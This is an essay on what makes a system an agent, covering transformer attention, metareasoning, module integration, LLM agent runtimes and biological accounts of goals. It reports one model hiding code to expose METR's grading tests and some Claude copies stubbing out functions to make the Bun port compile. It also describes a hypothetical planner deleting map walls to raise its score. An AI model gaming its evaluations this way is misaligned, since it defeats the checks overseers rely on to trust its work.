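Engineers also use the word "attention" for an operation in the transformers behind most language models. Vaswani and colleagues gave it this form in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, called a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. To update one word, the network multiplies that word's query by the key of every word it can use, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because longer keys tend to give larger scores. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values.

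Suppose each key contains four numbers and three words get scores of 4, 2 and 0. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first word's value contributes the most to the result, but the other two still contribute.

This operation clearly weights its inputs. Its capacity is limited only in that one word can't gain weight unless others lose it. The network still computes a key, a value and a score for a word that ends up with almost no weight, so ignoring a word saves no computation. The network also usually runs many of these operations side by side, each with its own weights. By contrast, someone following one conversation at a party takes in very little of the others.

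Goals can affect the attention weights, because the queries depend on the text, which includes any instructions. The words near the date of a letter may get more weight when a user asks for the date than when they ask for the sender's name. But the formula is the same for instructions as for any other text. Whether an instruction works as a goal depends on what the rest of the network does with it.

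The attention operation is even less closely tied to action. A heavily weighted word may not affect the output, because later layers can cancel its contribution or leave it unused. To find out whether the word guided the output, an experimenter would have to change its contribution, much as Bush and colleagues changed the arrows in Sokoban.

A large weight in one of these operations therefore isn't attention in the psychological sense. A language model as a whole might still attend, if changing its task changes which information determines what it does. The operation makes this easier, but a network could do it in other ways.

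### Does controlling attention require a model of it?

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain needs a model of its own attention to control it deliberately. According to his attention schema theory, the brain uses this simplified model, called an attention schema, to track where attention is and predict where it will go. Graziano compares deliberately controlling attention to moving an arm, which requires a model of the arm. When a sudden noise draws our attention, it is more like something pushing the arm, which requires no model. He thinks we use the same kind of model to predict what other people will do, since someone who is attending closely to an object is likely to react to it.

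The good regulator theorem doesn't show that a controller needs a model in any interesting sense, so attention schema theory depends on evidence that an attention schema helps control attention.

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) looked for this benefit in a simulated game. A ball moved across a grid, and a network had to catch it with a paddle at the bottom. Random noise covered the grid except inside a small window, the "spotlight" of attention, which the network also had to move. The network learned by trial and error to track the ball with both the spotlight and the paddle. Its attention schema was an extra input that showed where the spotlight was.

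| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Schema available throughout | The network learned to control the spotlight and catch the ball |
| Schema disabled after learning | Performance fell sharply |
| Schema absent from the start | Learning was impaired |

In principle, the network could have learned the game without the schema, because the noise-free patch already showed where the spotlight was. Wilterson and Graziano conclude that even a simple attention schema can greatly help a system that controls attention, and that the brain has such a schema for this reason.

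The second result is weak evidence, since a network that has learned to rely on any input will probably do worse without it. The third is better evidence, but it shows that the schema was useful to one kind of learner, not that it was necessary. The experimenters also supplied the schema ready-made, and a direct reading of almost any important quantity might help a network that would otherwise have to work it out from a noisy picture.

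Piefke and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, therefore asked whether a network would develop a schema by itself. They used a similar game and a different learning method, and gave the network a spare resource with no assigned use. The harder it was for the network to tell where its attention was, the more it used this resource to keep track. So a schema can emerge from training, depending on how much the network needs one. A system that can easily tell where its attention is has little use for a separate model, so controlling attention doesn't always require one.

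### When is further thought worth its cost?

Decision theory offers a way to calculate what a system should attend to. Computation takes time, so a system that can't compute everything has to choose what to compute. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of computation = expected utility of the action chosen after computing − expected utility of the action chosen without computing − cost of the time taken

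Suppose the cart knows a route that takes 20 seconds. A second route, through a storeroom, has a 40% chance of taking 10 seconds and a 60% chance of taking 40, so it averages 28 seconds. Without calculating further, the cart should take the known route. If it first calculates how long the storeroom route takes, it will use the storeroom when that takes 10 seconds and the known route otherwise. The average is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 seconds. The calculation is worth doing if it takes less than the 4 seconds it saves on average.

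Suppose a third route has a 10% chance of taking 10 seconds and otherwise takes 40. Working out its length would save, on average, 0.1 × 10 = 1 second compared with the known route. If each calculation takes 2 seconds, the cart saves time by examining the storeroom route but loses time by examining the third. It should therefore process information about the storeroom route and ignore the third, and this priority comes entirely from its goal of arriving quickly.

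A computation that can't change what the system does next has no value at that moment, however much it reveals. On the cart's original floor, moving east is a best first move whether the door is open or shut, and the cart will sense which it is once it is next to the door. Working this out before setting off would waste time.

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time, so this approach faces a regress like the one Henry described. Working out the exact value can take longer than the computation itself. Russell and Wefald used quick estimates instead, for example by assuming that the system will act immediately after the computation. Such estimates can be wrong, because two computations may be useless separately but valuable together. But they stop the regress, because the system applies them without first deciding whether to, so the selection again ends in a rule that the system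 doesn't choose.

### Too much information

*Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, a 2024 LessWrong post by tailcalled, argues that the usual account of agents overlooks the problem of selecting which information to model. In that account, roughly, a system takes in information, builds the best model it can and picks the best action. But the world contains far too much information to model. A video of moving cubes may contain more information about scratches and reflections than about the cubes' motion, even though a few numbers can describe that motion. A system that tried to capture as much information as possible would spend most of its effort on those details.

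The post proposes giving priority to whatever involves the most energy. For example, a moving cube has far more energy than the light reflected from a scratch. The argument is informal, and energy is at best a rough guide. The light from a red traffic signal has little energy, but a driver who ignores it may die. The signal does warn of a collision, which involves a great deal of energy, but the driver cares about the collision because of the harm it would do. The driver could safely ignore an equally energetic event that harmed nobody, so priority has to depend on the system's goals as well as on the physics.

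### Attention as a consequence of limits

Attention looks more like a consequence of pursuing goals with limited resources than a separate mark of agency. Selection without a goal can be mere sorting, as with the gumballs, and a system with unlimited computation would have no reason to leave anything out, even if it had a goal.

Wu would disagree with the second point. He argues that even someone who could process all the information for all four kicks at once would have to select, because nobody can kick both balls with both legs at the same time. This shows that the person must select a response and a target, but not that they must ignore any information when choosing them. A cart with unlimited computing power could take the depot, the parcel and the person into account before every move and still drive toward only one of them. Its body limits it to one target at a time. Real carts also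 ignore some of what they sense, because their computing power is limited.

Wu also denies that attention is something extra. He says that once a system has several inputs, several responses and something that favours some couplings between them over others, "nothing more need be added". If a goal is what favours those couplings, then explaining how the system uses its goal to choose actions also explains much of its attention.

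Attention can still be useful evidence about a system's structure, because selecting what matters makes a program much shorter. Suppose the three objects can each be on any of the fourteen squares. For each position of the cart, a table covering all three objects needs 14³ = 2,744 rows. If only one object matters to the current task, a program that first selects that object needs fourteen. The full table grows exponentially with the number of objects, while the selective program needs only a way to pick out the right one. A limit on description length like the one Altair proposed would therefore favour systems that attend, provided that most of what they sense is irrelevant to the task.

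## Do perception, memory, planning and action add up to one agent?

If nothing updates controller C's map, the sensor readings never reach the search routine. The parcel cart then keeps pushing at a shut door, even though its sensors and search routine both work.

A list of an agent's parts, such as Altair's world model, goals and a process that uses both, doesn't cover this kind of failure. Avoiding it requires integration, meaning that perception, memory, planning and action depend on one another in a way that serves common goals. Attention helps by selecting which information guides the next action, but only if that information can reach the parts of the system that use it.

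### Comparing options takes copies

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell argue that an agent must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They accept that looser definitions can be useful, but they want to capture the kind of deliberation people do every day.

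Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise, and its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The bus is the better choice if its expected utility is higher than −3. To compare the two, the person has to use the same model of the morning at least twice, once with walking added and once with the bus. Adlam and colleagues describe this as making a copy of the world model for each action.

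Ordinary computers copy information so easily that nobody thinks of copying as a requirement. In quantum physics it is a severe one, because no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state 0, in state 1 or in a combination a·0 + b·1. Suppose a machine copies the two basic states correctly, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes are linear, so they act on each term of a combination separately. The machine therefore turns the combination into

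a·00 + b·11

Two true copies would instead be

(a·0 + b·1)(a·0 + b·1) = a²·00 + ab·01 + ab·10 + b²·11

The two results match only if a or b is zero. If a and b are equal, measuring the machine's output gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time, whereas measuring two true copies would give each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time.

A purely quantum agent in purely quantum surroundings therefore can't copy what it finds there into a world model. It could remove a state from its surroundings and store it, but its model would then describe something no longer there. Even with an endless supply of identical specimens, the agent could try two actions on separate specimens but couldn't reliably act on the comparison. If a process performs whichever action succeeded when the results are clear-cut, linearity makes it perform a mixture of both actions when the results are combinations of these.

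These results give a physical meaning to the contrast between reacting and deliberating. A purely quantum system can exactly carry out a process that applies a single calculation to its input, because that process needs no copies, whereas comparing several options does. Adlam and colleagues call this distinction sharp in the quantum case but a matter of degree in ordinary systems, since even a system that models its surroundings relies partly on similarities to past cases. The argument can't be used to distinguish between ordinary programs, because any of them can copy information. It also rests on the assumption that the model, the comparison and the action belong to one system.

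### The lesson from machine vision

In The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that engineers can't take this unity for granted. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, while others combine such information over a wider area. Engineers then tried to build machine vision from similar pieces. They worked separately on detecting edges, inferring shape from shading and estimating motion, and meant to combine them later. For decades, the results were brittle, and it was very hard to recognise an object in different lighting or when something partly hid it.

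Zador expects that anyone who joins perception, planning and action modules and hopes robust goal-directed behaviour will emerge will be similarly disappointed. Neuroscientists can map the circuits for fighting or mating, but he thinks it may be harder to explain how an animal balances many competing objectives over long periods.

This history is better evidence about engineering methods than about dividing a system into parts. The neural networks that succeeded at vision also process an image in stages, but training adjusts all the stages together to improve the final answer. Earlier systems may have had trouble because people designed each piece without knowing what the others would need from it. The Sokoban networks support this reading. Nobody designed them to extend routes or erase bad ones, but training gave them weights that do both.

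### Three consistent modules and an inconsistent cart

Combining parts can go wrong even if every part reasons perfectly. Suppose three modules in the cart each answer three yes-or-no questions before a trip: will the battery last (p), is the route clear (q), and are both true (p and q)? The cart adopts the majority's answer to each question.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
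| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The cart concludes that the battery will last and that the route is clear, but also that these aren't both true. A component that used the first two answers would start the trip, while one that used the third would cancel it.

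In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it meets three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent answers from the modules, give every module equal weight, and settle each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for all questions.

The cart therefore has to give up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the battery and the route and derive the third answer by logic, which gives "yes" even though two of the three modules output "no" for that question. Or it could let the module with the battery sensor settle the battery question. Engineers commonly divide the work this way, so their modules seldom need to vote. But specialized modules can overlap. Suppose one module predicts the battery's life, another checks the route, and a third has learned from past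 trips to predict directly whether both answers will be "yes". If the first two output "yes" and the third outputs "no", something has to determine which answer to reject.

List and Pettit concluded that a group such as a court or a company can be an agent in its own right, but that its view on one question must sometimes depend on its views on other questions, not only on what its members think about that question. Similarly, the cart needs a process that compares the modules' answers with each other.

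### One agent or four?

Franklin and Graesser describe a much simpler program, Sumpy, which maintains the files on a Unix computer. It has four parts. Wanderer moves around the file system, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up makes backup copies, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part uses some commands to sense the system and others to act on it, runs continuously and has its own simple agenda. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, each part is therefore an agent, and so is Sumpy as a whole.

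The parts hardly communicate, although some can suppress the actions of others. Franklin and Graesser argue that Wanderer is autonomous even though Compressor can stop it, just as a person in a lift is still autonomous despite being unable to move around freely.

In other programs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest layer acts, so no layer is likely to be an agent by itself. A group of agents also doesn't always form a larger agent. When several scheduling programs arrange a meeting for their users, they pursue a common goal, but the group disperses afterwards and may never form again. Franklin and Graesser call it a society of agents rather than a single agent, because it doesn't persist.

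By this standard, a single agent can have very little integration. If Compressor started to compress a file while Back-Up was copying it, the copy might be useless, and the definition doesn't require Sumpy to detect this. We therefore learn less about such a program by counting agents than by finding out whether its parts help or hinder each other.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant treat conflict between an agent's parts as a general problem in *Embedded Agency*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside the game, with Emmy, who is part of her own world. Emmy is made of parts, like everything else in that world, and those parts may work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant call the task of preventing this "subsystem alignment".

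For example, suppose the cart's search routine learns from a score that rises when it finds shorter routes, and it can also write to the map. It could raise its score by deleting walls from the map, and the cart would then drive into the real ones. More careful design could close this loophole, but Demski and Garrabrant also worry about parts that nobody designed. A powerful search for useful components might select one that pursues a different goal, as long as pursuing that goal gave good results during the search.

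### A committee that nobody can exploit

Parts with different goals can still make a fairly coherent whole. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes a committee that accepts a change only if no member would lose by it. Suppose one part of the cart scores each plan for speed and another scores it for saving the battery. Plan A scores 3 for speed and 1 for the battery, and plan B scores 1 for speed and 3 for the battery. The cart keeps whichever plan it already has, because switching from A to B would lower the speed score and switching from B to A would lower the battery score.

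Nobody can exploit this cart through a series of swaps. In the usual example of exploitation, someone accepts a trader's offers one after another until they have what they started with, minus several fees. The committee never accepts a change that lowers either score, so no series of changes can leave it with a worse version of a plan it already had.

Yet the cart doesn't act as if it maximised a single number. If it valued A and B equally, it would give up B for any plan slightly better than A, such as one that scores 4 for speed and 1 for the battery. The committee rejects this swap too, because the battery score would still fall from 3 to 1. The cart's final plan therefore depends on which plan it started with. Wentworth points out that a market can behave this way, since traders only make exchanges that suit both sides.

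Avoiding exploitation is easy, however. A committee that refused every change would manage it, and so would Dennett's lectern. The right to refuse can also leave every member worse off. Suppose the cart has a plan that scores 2 for both speed and the battery. Tomorrow it will be offered, with equal probability, either a plan that scores 6 for speed and 1 for the battery or one that scores 1 for speed and 6 for the battery. One part would block each offer, so both parts would stay at 2. If they agreed in advance to accept whichever offer came, each would average 3.5. In a later post, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell use this kind of argument to suggest that such committees tend to turn into something closer to a single maximiser.

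Wentworth's committee addresses only part of Demski and Garrabrant's concern. It shows that parts with different goals can form a coherent system if a fixed rule settles their conflicts and every part has accurate information. It doesn't help if one part can tamper with the rule or the information, as the search routine did when it deleted walls from the map.

### The Cartesian cut

In agents built on language models, the parts come from different processes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such an agent as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime. The core is a neural network that was first trained to predict text and may have had other training since. It produces text, including plans and requests to use tools. The runtime is ordinary software that turns these requests into actions.

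The runtime starts each cycle by putting together a prompt from the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The core replies with reasoning and a request, such as a search or a piece of code to run. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the record and starts again. It also controls what the system remembers, which tools it may use, how often it retries and when it stops. The core can take any of this into account only if the runtime includes it in the prompt.

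The paper calls this boundary the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body, and contrasts it with the brain. Circuits in the spinal cord keep an animal upright, higher circuits choose between competing behaviours, and still higher ones predict what will happen. These layers constantly affect one another, and the animal uses its predictions to control its behaviour. A language model, by contrast, starts with prediction, and engineers add control later. The paper doesn't conclude that AI systems should resemble brains, since much of the brain's organisation may be an accident of evolution.

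The split has advantages. Text and code record the solutions people reached after correcting their mistakes, so a core that learned from them starts with methods it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Every action also passes through a readable request, which developers can log, block or run in isolation.

This design also has drawbacks. Information that the designers didn't think to put in the prompt can't affect the core's choices. Small changes in the prompt's format can change the system's behaviour, so a badly designed runtime can make a capable model look weak. The core's written reasoning may not be what led to its choice. A core that learned from records of other people's actions may misjudge how often its own will fail. Errors can also build up over many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing repairs the failures, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of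 the time.

The paper sorts current designs by where control lies:

| Design | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | With people and institutions. The model plans, checks or advises but doesn't act on its own. | People keep the authority to act | People may rely on bad advice, or the model may steer them through its recommendations |
| Cartesian agents | Split between the learned core and the runtime | Quick to build, adjust and monitor | Sensitive to the runtime's details, with errors that build up over long tasks |
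| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system, including its memory and its decisions about when to stop | May adapt better when conditions change | Harder to inspect and restrain |

The boundaries between these designs are moving as developers increasingly train models on the results of using tools. A model trained this way can learn when to retry, what to remember and when to stop, so the runtime may remain but makes fewer of the decisions. According to the paper, this is likely to make agents more coherent over long tasks and harder to oversee from outside.

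The same model can score very differently with different runtimes. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a specialised runtime and 62.7% with the test's neutral one. A score of this kind therefore measures the model and runtime together, though this comparison doesn't show what the model could do with no runtime at all.

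### Long tasks with and without a clear answer

Zador described agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over long periods, and wrote that nobody could yet trust an agent based on a language model even to submit a grant proposal through a government website. Results from 2026 partly tested that claim.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with evidence from public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is right, agents assembled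 from a core and a runtime can keep working toward a goal for far longer than Zador's remark suggests.

These gains are clearest where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in the update that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

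Work inside companies shows a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. In earlier figures covered by Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026).

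Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, supports the view that realistic work is harder. It gives agents up to eight hours for tasks in eleven fields, such as finance and chip design. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best agent completed 12% of the tasks, and no agent completed any of the legal ones. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered some of the scores.

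None of these figures measures integration directly. A model that designs useless tests may lack knowledge or taste rather than coordination between its parts. Success can also mislead. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. This required it to find a weakness, plan how to exploit it and carry out the plan over several steps. Its abilities worked together well, but apparently to get a high score rather than to do the task METR had set.

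### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in unusual detail how a very long task succeeded. Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. In May 2026, Sumner had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The translation took eleven days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the busiest times. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

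Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he isn't a neutral witness. He says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now runs on the Rust version. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than any public release at the time, which is some outside confirmation that the Rust version works.

The runtime did much of the coordinating. Sumner used about 50 "workflows", programs that hand out tasks in a loop. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked only for faults, and another applied the corrections. All worked from a shared guide to translating common patterns and a shared table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Later, about 16,000 compiler error messages became the list of tasks. Bun's existing tests make over a million checks and use neither Zig nor Rust, so Sumner could use them to check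 whether the new version behaved like the old one.

After a trial on three files, Sumner started the workflow on all 1,448. It failed about two minutes later because the copies were running commands that hid or discarded each other's changes. He had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands and divided the work among four separate folders. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, some copies replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner gave the reviewing copies a new rule to reject such workarounds. He spent most of the eleven days reading the output and having the workflows repaired.

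The new version of Bun passed all its tests before Sumner adopted it, but he and his team later found 19 new faults, which they have since fixed. One came from a check that also added a file to a list. Rust leaves this kind of check out of the finished program, so the program never added the file.

The port supports Zador's warning against simply combining modules, but it also shows that ordinary engineering can supply the missing coordination, at least for a task like this one. The old program defined nearly everything the new one should do, and the tests caught most departures from it. The copies of Claude didn't have to weigh competing objectives over a long period or decide that a goal was no longer worth pursuing, both of which Zador thinks animals do well.

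### What would count as integration?

A system can succeed or fail for reasons other than integration, so integration has to be tested separately. The port and the cart suggest what to look for.

The parts of an integrated system share information, so when one part detects something that matters to another, the second should act on it. An experimenter can test this by shutting the door in front of the cart's sensors and checking whether the search routine returns a different route. Controller C passes if its sensors update the map and fails if they don't, although it has the same parts either way.

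An integrated system also needs a way to settle conflicts between its goals. Suppose the cart has to deliver parcels and keep its battery from running out. An experimenter can vary the battery's charge and the parcel's urgency. If the cart recharges later when the parcel is urgent, it is weighing one goal against the other. If it always stops to recharge at 10%, it has a fixed priority, much like Sumpy's parts when one suppresses another. A fixed priority prevents deadlock but can't adjust to how urgent the delivery is.

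Finally, one part should be able to correct errors in another. An experimenter can add a false wall to the map and see whether the cart uses its sensor readings to remove it. The cart should also use the map and its record of recent commands to discount a faulty sensor reading, such as one that shows it jumping three squares in one move.

The port of Bun had all of these features to some extent. The copies shared information through the documents and the code, the workflows set priorities between tasks, and the reviewers, the compiler and the tests corrected errors. But these arrangements were mostly part of the runtime, and Sumner had them changed when they were at fault. So the best-integrated system included the models, the runtime and Sumner. Any one copy of Claude accounted for only a small share of that integration, and all the copies together still lacked Sumner's role in repairing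 the workflows.

### Measuring how well the parts work together

Existing measures cover some of this, but none of the best-known ones seems to cover all of it. The simplest is total correlation, which adds up the entropies of the parts and subtracts the entropy of the whole:

H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

If two parts always display the same random bit, their total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and if they display independent bits, it is zero. Total correlation measures how much information the parts share, but not whether they use it. Two clocks that receive the same radio signal are highly correlated, but neither uses the other's reading.

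Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness uses a quantity called Φ, which measures, roughly, how much of the causal influence among a system's parts would be lost if the system were cut at its weakest point. But in 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, regular network of simple logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ while doing nothing of interest. A high Φ therefore doesn't show that the parts serve any goal. MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' score, measures goal-directedness but ignores how a system's parts fit together.

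A better measure would combine the two ideas. An experimenter could cut one connection, leave the parts intact and measure how much worse the system does at its goals. When the door is shut, the cart reaches the depot in six moves, but it never arrives if the connection from its sensors to its map is cut. When the door is open, cutting the connection makes no difference, so the experimenter would have to average over many circumstances. They would also have to cut connections in combination, because a camera and a bumper might each be able to correct the map if the other failed. And they would need to know which goals to measure the system against.

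Nobody has measured current AI agents in this way. The closest evidence is the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, but the scores come from two different runtimes, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of any single connection. Nobody has repeated the port of Bun without an engineer to repair the workflows, so there is nothing to compare it with.

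## Must an agent's goals be its own?

An experimenter has to know a system's goals to measure how well its parts serve them. In the parcel cart's case, an engineer typed the depot's position into controller C. That seems to identify the cart's goal, but the goal may belong to the engineer, and the cart may have no more goals than a hammer does. On this view, an agent needs an intrinsic goal, one that belongs to the system itself and wasn't merely assigned to it. Improving the cart's map or planner wouldn't give it such a goal.

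Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and argues that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even if it runs inside a robot. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

### Organisms and algorithms

A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working structures only under the right chemical conditions. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what passes in and out. These processes depend on each other, and all stop if the cell can't draw energy from its surroundings. This self-manufacture is usually called autopoiesis. In Jaeger's view, it gives the cell a first goal, staying alive, that nobody assigned. A program's goals always come from outside, because people supply its instructions, its data and the target that training adjusts it toward.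 He thinks this is also true of large language models, since engineers set them the task of completing text, however broad that task is.

Computers also keep software separate from hardware, so one machine can run many programs. A program doesn't build the processor it runs on, and storing, erasing and reloading it doesn't affect how well it works. Cells have no such division. A cell uses its genes to make the enzymes that read those genes, and the enzymes' final shape depends on conditions that no gene specifies.

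Jaeger takes his last difference from the statistician Leonard Savage, who distinguished small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as chess, every possible situation and move is defined in advance. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and a problem isn't clearly defined until something picks out what matters. Jaeger places organisms in a large world and algorithms in a small one, which consists of their code, their data and the rules of the computer they run on.

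### Can a program work out what is relevant?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use the point about large worlds to argue that agency isn't computation. To solve a problem by search, a program needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a list of the features that matter. Nobody can list in advance every feature of the world that might matter, and the relevant ones have no property in common. If the program treats the choice of features as another search problem, that search needs its own list of features, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because the system must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply one. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms must pick out what is relevant by a process that no algorithm fully captures.

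Jaeger and colleagues add a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that if a system's working parts all produce one another, as a cell's do, any algorithmic model of it will be incomplete. They compare this to Gödel's proof that every sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some truths unproven. Both claims are about completeness, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program could approximate what organisms do.

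The simplest example that Jaeger and colleagues give is a problem for their regress argument. A bacterium swims toward sugar and away from poison by changing how often its flagella alter their motion. They count this as solving the problem of relevance, yet they describe it as an evolved habit with very little flexibility, which trial and error produced over countless generations. The bacterium inherits a rule for responding to certain chemicals, so it doesn't search a list of everything that might matter. If an inherited rule is enough to stop the regress in a bacterium, a built-in rule can stop it in a program, just as fixed rules ended the regresses about attention.

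Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the bacterium's rule serves its own survival, while the program's rule serves somebody else. That may be true, but it concerns whose goal the rule serves, not whether a computer could follow it.

The contrast between large and small worlds has a similar weakness. Controller C's map is a small world, but the cart drives on a real floor, where its wheels can slip on a wet square that the map doesn't show. Jaeger often compares a physical organism with an abstract algorithm. It would be fairer to compare the organism with a running machine, which uses energy, wears out and meets things that its designers left out. He does consider robots, but his objection is that people have to supply their sensors and motors, which is again a point about where the machine came from.

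Even if Rosen was right, that would show only that no program can completely reproduce a cell. A program could still have its own goals without being an exact copy of a living thing. Being impossible to compute also isn't enough to make something an agent. No algorithm predicts the exact timing of a Geiger counter's clicks, but nobody considers the counter an agent. So Jaeger's conclusion depends on his other premise, that only a self-maintaining system can have goals.

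### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the best-known account of that premise in *Defining Agency* (2009). They derive three conditions from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment.

The first is individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell doesn't need one, because it produces its own membrane. Abel and colleagues reply that any boundary depends on the observer's frame, as with the person holding a stick. But self-production gives a reason to draw that person's boundary at the hand, because the body makes and repairs the hand but not the stick.

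The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't settle it either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. They therefore look for a change in the conditions of the interaction:

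dS/dt = F_Q(S, E),  dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),  Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment. Q stands for the conditions under which they affect each other, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The system and the environment play the same role in the first two equations. According to the third, the system's own state changes p, which is part of Q, during some period T. The diver's muscles do this by taking the diver off the edge, after which gravity makes the diver fall.

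The third condition is normativity. An agent's activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent's own organisation. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but a cell can fail to recover from damage, and then it ceases to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on several cases:

| Case | Makes itself an individual? | Active source? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
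|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the person with the tremor is still an agent when they reach for a cup.

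A thermostat meets at most one of these conditions. It changes how the heater affects the room, which is arguably enough for asymmetry. But a factory made it, and if the room gets too cold, only the people in it suffer. The cart fails for the same reasons, whichever controller it uses. Even controller C, which plans, fails the conditions, while the bacterium meets them without planning. The conditions therefore classify systems differently from every test based on models and planning.

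If the cart also recharged its own battery, its behaviour would help keep it running. But unlike a dead bacterium, a cart with a flat battery can start again once someone charges it. A cart that also made its own parts and replaced them as they wore out would come much closer to meeting the conditions, even if an ordinary program controlled it. Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition isn't restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* also notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses this approach to argue that some systems made of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

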